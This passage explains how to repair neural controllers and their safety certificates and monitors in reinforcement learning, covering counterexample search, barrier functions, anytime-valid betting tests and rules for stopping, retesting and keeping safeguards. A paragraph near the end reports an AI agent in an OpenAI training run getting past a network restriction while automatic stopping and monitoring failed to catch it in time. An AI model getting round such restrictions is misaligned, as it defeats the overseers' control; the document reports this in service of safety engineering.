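$$V(s_0)=\min_{t} c(s_t).$$

If the pendulum fails at half a radian, c could be 0.5 − |θ|, and a run that reaches 0.7 rad has a value of −0.2. A *counterexample* is a starting state from which the current controller reaches an unsafe state, so its true value is negative. The algorithm works as follows:

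1. Search for counterexamples to the current controller.
2. Retrain the critic so that it gives a negative value to every known counterexample that still fails.
3. Change the controller to maximise its return, on condition that the critic gives every known counterexample a value of at least zero.
4. Simulate the known counterexamples, and go back to step 2 if any still fails.
5. Search again, add new counterexamples to the old ones, and repeat until none remains.

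The critic lets the algorithm check each small change to the controller in step 3 without simulating a whole run. This saves computation and avoids gradients through a long run, which tend to explode. Step 2 comes first because the critic can be wrong. If it gives a failing start a value of +0.1, the condition in step 3 already holds, so step 3 does not correct the controller for that start.

The algorithm can also return to a controller it has already repaired. Suppose the first repair turns controller A into controller B, which fails in a different way. If the critic then trains only on B's failures, it may forget A's, and step 3 may bring A back. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data to prevent this.

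Boetius and Leue cannot guarantee that the algorithm ends. If it does, the strength of the result depends on whether a verifier or a falsifier searched for counterexamples. A *verifier* finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it finds none, the controller is safe from every starting state. A *falsifier* reports only genuine counterexamples but may miss some, so finding none does not prove that the controller is safe. Similar algorithms have repaired neural networks in supervised learning, but Boetius and Leue report no experiments with this one.

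If an incomplete monitor supplies c, any danger it misses has a value of at least zero, so even a perfect verifier will not detect it. Engineers have to correct c before they start. They also have to remove unrecoverable states from the set of starting states, because no controller can recover from them and the algorithm would never end.

### Repair from monitored runs

A verifier needs a model of the system. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, assume that engineers can run the system but don't know its equations. They repair a neural-network controller together with its certificate. For safety, the certificate is a *barrier function* B, which must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever B is at least zero, its rate of change must also satisfy

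$$\dot B + B \ge 0.$$

The closer B gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative and the system stays safe. If all three conditions hold everywhere, B proves that the controller is safe.

Their first monitor checks the conditions at each observed state and estimates the rate of change from two successive observations. Suppose B falls from 0.50 to 0.46 in 0.05 seconds. The rate is −0.8, and −0.8 + 0.50 is negative, so the monitor warns even though B is still well above zero. A fall to 0.48 in the same time would not have triggered a warning. Their second monitor estimates how much time remains before the system violates the safety requirement or the certificate, and warns if that time is too short.

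The warnings provide new training data for both the controller and the certificate. After both are retrained, the monitor checks new runs, and this repeats until the monitor finds no more violations. Yu and colleagues report that this process repaired controllers from an existing learning method and raised their safety rate on two control tasks. Warnings have an advantage over crash data partly because they can identify states in which a violation has become inevitable but has not yet happened.

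Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee correctness at every state when the dynamics are unknown. The process ends when the monitor raises no warnings in the runs it has checked. Even 300 fresh, independent runs without a warning would be compatible with a problem in up to 1% of runs. The method also takes the set of unsafe states as given, so it can't correct for a hazard missing from that set.

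### Testing a certificate at every step

Random disturbances make a certificate harder to check because they can move B in the wrong direction. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (October 2026) addresses this case, using a barrier function with the opposite sign from Yu and colleagues'. B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of B. For example, if B starts at 0.02, the risk is at most 2%.

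A learned B may break the last condition, either from the start or after the environment changes. An engineer could test for this during operation, but repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. An *anytime-valid* test limits the chance of any false alarm across all the checks, however often the engineer checks and whenever they decide to stop.

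The test works like a series of bets that B will rise. A score M starts at 1 and changes at every step:

$$M_{t+1}=M_t\big[1+\lambda_t\,(B(s_{t+1})-B(s_t))\big].$$

The stake λ depends only on what has already happened, and is at most 1/B(s_t) so that M cannot become negative. If B goes from 0.10 to 0.12 with a stake of 5, M grows by 10%. The stake rises when B has recently been rising, and is zero when B's recent changes add up to a fall. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make M grow on average, and the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%, the alarm sounds when M reaches 20.

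This limit applies to each episode separately, so a thousand episodes with a valid certificate could produce as many as 50 false alarms on average. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5% across all thousand, an engineer could divide the 5% equally among the episodes, but M would then have to reach 20,000 before the alarm sounded.

The test does not guarantee that the system is safe or that the test will detect an invalid certificate. Suppose a run starts with B at 0.3, and B rises steadily to 1 as the system leaves the safe set. The cap on the stake limits M to 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so no alarm sounds. The certificate allowed up to 30% of runs from that state to leave the safe set, so one exit is weak evidence against it.

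An alarm can also go off when the system stays safe. In one simulated system, an added disturbance invalidated the certificate and 47% of runs set off the alarm, but none left the safe set.

### What stopping and updating achieved

The paper measured the effect of stopping at the alarm on two systems that did become unsafe. One, System 3, is a simulated benchmark whose learned certificate was invalid from the start. The other is a robot arm controlled by a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into movements. The experiment introduced six faults in the arm, such as rotated movement commands or a push to its hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a set workspace. The figures cover a million runs of System 3 and 180 runs of the faulty arm in each setting.

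| | No stop | Stop at the alarm | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 3, unsafe runs | 42.88% | 22.69% | 0.04% |
| System 3, runs with an alarm | 46.69% | 46.69% | 0% |
| Robot arm, unsafe runs | 46.11% | 10.56% | 0.56% |
| Robot arm, runs with an alarm | 76.11% | 76.11% | 18.33% |
| Robot arm, tasks completed | 6.67% | 5.56% | 56.11% |

On System 3, stopping at the alarm prevented just under half of the unsafe runs. Retraining the controller and the certificate together on the collected runs then removed almost all of them. But 0.04% of runs, or about 400 in a million, were still unsafe. None of these set off an alarm, so an engineer who judged the repair by alarms alone would have concluded that it was complete.

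On the robot arm, stopping cut the unsafe runs from 83 to 19. In many of the runs without an advance alarm, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to raise one. Stopping did little for task completion, which recovered only after an update corrected the arm's actions using the collected runs.

These are large improvements, but the repaired systems started from the same states as before. The results don't show how well the repairs would work from new starting states or, for the arm, with a fault other than the six.

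### Retesting with the current controller

A repaired monitor should detect the misses that prompted the repair, but detecting them is little evidence that it will catch the misses nobody has found. The retest should therefore also include new hazards, some similar to the old misses and the rest from runs of the current controller, since coverage in the driving study fell as the controller improved. The repair also changes what the controller learns, so engineers should repeat the test after further training.

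Repeated repairs create the same problem as repeated looks at a certificate, because each retest is another chance to pass by luck. Detecting all 59 of 59 fresh hazards in a single test bounds the miss rate at 5% with 95% confidence. But if the true miss rate is 5% and the repairs don't improve it, each retest has a 4.8% chance of a clean result, and ten retests have a 39% chance of producing at least one.

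To avoid this, engineers can divide the 5% chance of error between the attempts. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* suggests halving the allowed chance of error each time as one way to control false alarms across episodes, and the same idea works for retests. If the first attempt gets half of the 5%, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, the attempts need clean results on 72, 86 and 99 fresh hazards.

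### Rules for stopping and for tightening thresholds

If a serious miss is systematic, training on the real system should stop immediately, because the controller can return to the missed region in every episode. Work can continue in a simulator while engineers repair the monitor.

Random misses are less urgent if their rate stays within the limit the designer planned for. A betting score can also test whether it does. Suppose the designer accepts a miss rate of 1% per hazard and wants to notice a rise to 5%. The score starts at 1. Each miss multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and each detection multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Training stops when the score reaches 20. If the miss rate never exceeds 1%, the chance that the score ever stops training is at most 5%, however long training lasts.

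Under this rule, training stops at the second miss if the monitor has detected five or fewer hazards by then, and at the third miss if it has detected 44 or fewer. The rule reacts slowly after a long run without misses. After 100 detections, the score is about 0.016, and it takes five misses in a row to reach 20. The designer should therefore restart the score after a major change to the controller, and divide the 5% between restarts. The hazards must come from staged tests or audits, not from the monitor's own log.

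Tightening the threshold is a quick repair when the missed states score just on the safe side. The designer can move the threshold until it catches the recorded misses, then check how many safe actions the monitor now blocks. This repair works poorly when the monitor lacks a variable it needs, such as velocity in the angle-only monitor.

Varying the threshold over time also changes how many unsafe runs the alarm prevents. In the robot-arm experiment, the allowed false-alarm rate was 10%, so the standard test sounded the alarm when M reached 10. When runs were stopped at the alarm, this fixed threshold left 40 of the 180 runs unsafe. A patient version, whose threshold started at about 546 and fell to 10, left 65 unsafe. The impatient version used for the table's figures started at 3.7 and rose to 10, and it left 19 unsafe. None of the fault-free runs set off its alarm, but the guaranteed limit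 on the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to about 27%. An impatient threshold makes sense where unnecessary stops do little harm compared with unsafe runs.

### When to resume

Training can resume once engineers have explained the miss and corrected the stored labels, and the monitor has passed the retest with the current controller. Engineers should also check that an alarm triggers the intended response quickly enough. If the controller has learned to exploit the region the monitor missed, returning to an earlier checkpoint or starting a new training run may be safer than continuing with it.

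On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the reward had correctly penalised the behaviour. A later search found similar cases, and the monitor had not flagged all of them at the expected severity, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Training resumed on 1 October without internet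 access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The same article reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and had not verified the fixes. OpenAI has since introduced a central control that halts a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage of development or deployment.

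### Keeping or removing the safeguard at deployment

The safeguard should stay in place by default, especially if the controller will keep learning, because the Atari agents still attempted catastrophic actions after they had learned to avoid them. Removing the safeguard is reasonable only if learning is off, the environment matches the one used for testing, and the controller has passed its tests without it.

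Those tests can be long. Suppose the controller creates one hazard per 1,000 episodes and the monitor averts 90% of these hazards, leaving one violation per 10,000 episodes. To show that a retrained controller on its own is at least as safe as the original controller with the monitor, engineers would need to run it for about 30,000 episodes without a violation.

The case for removal is stronger when false alarms do harm, as hard braking can on a busy road. If hazards arise at a rate h, the safeguard averts a share c of them, and false interventions occur at a rate f, keeping it reduces total harm when

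$$h\,c\times\text{harm per violation} > f\times\text{harm per false intervention}.$$

If a hazard occurs once per 100 hours, coverage is 60% and there is one false intervention every 10 hours, the safeguard is worth keeping only if a violation is at least 17 times as harmful as a false intervention. A crash at speed would usually meet that condition, but a light bump in a car park might not. Before removing the safeguard, the operator could try a milder response to the alarm, such as slowing down instead of braking hard. This would make each false intervention less harmful but might also avert fewer violations.
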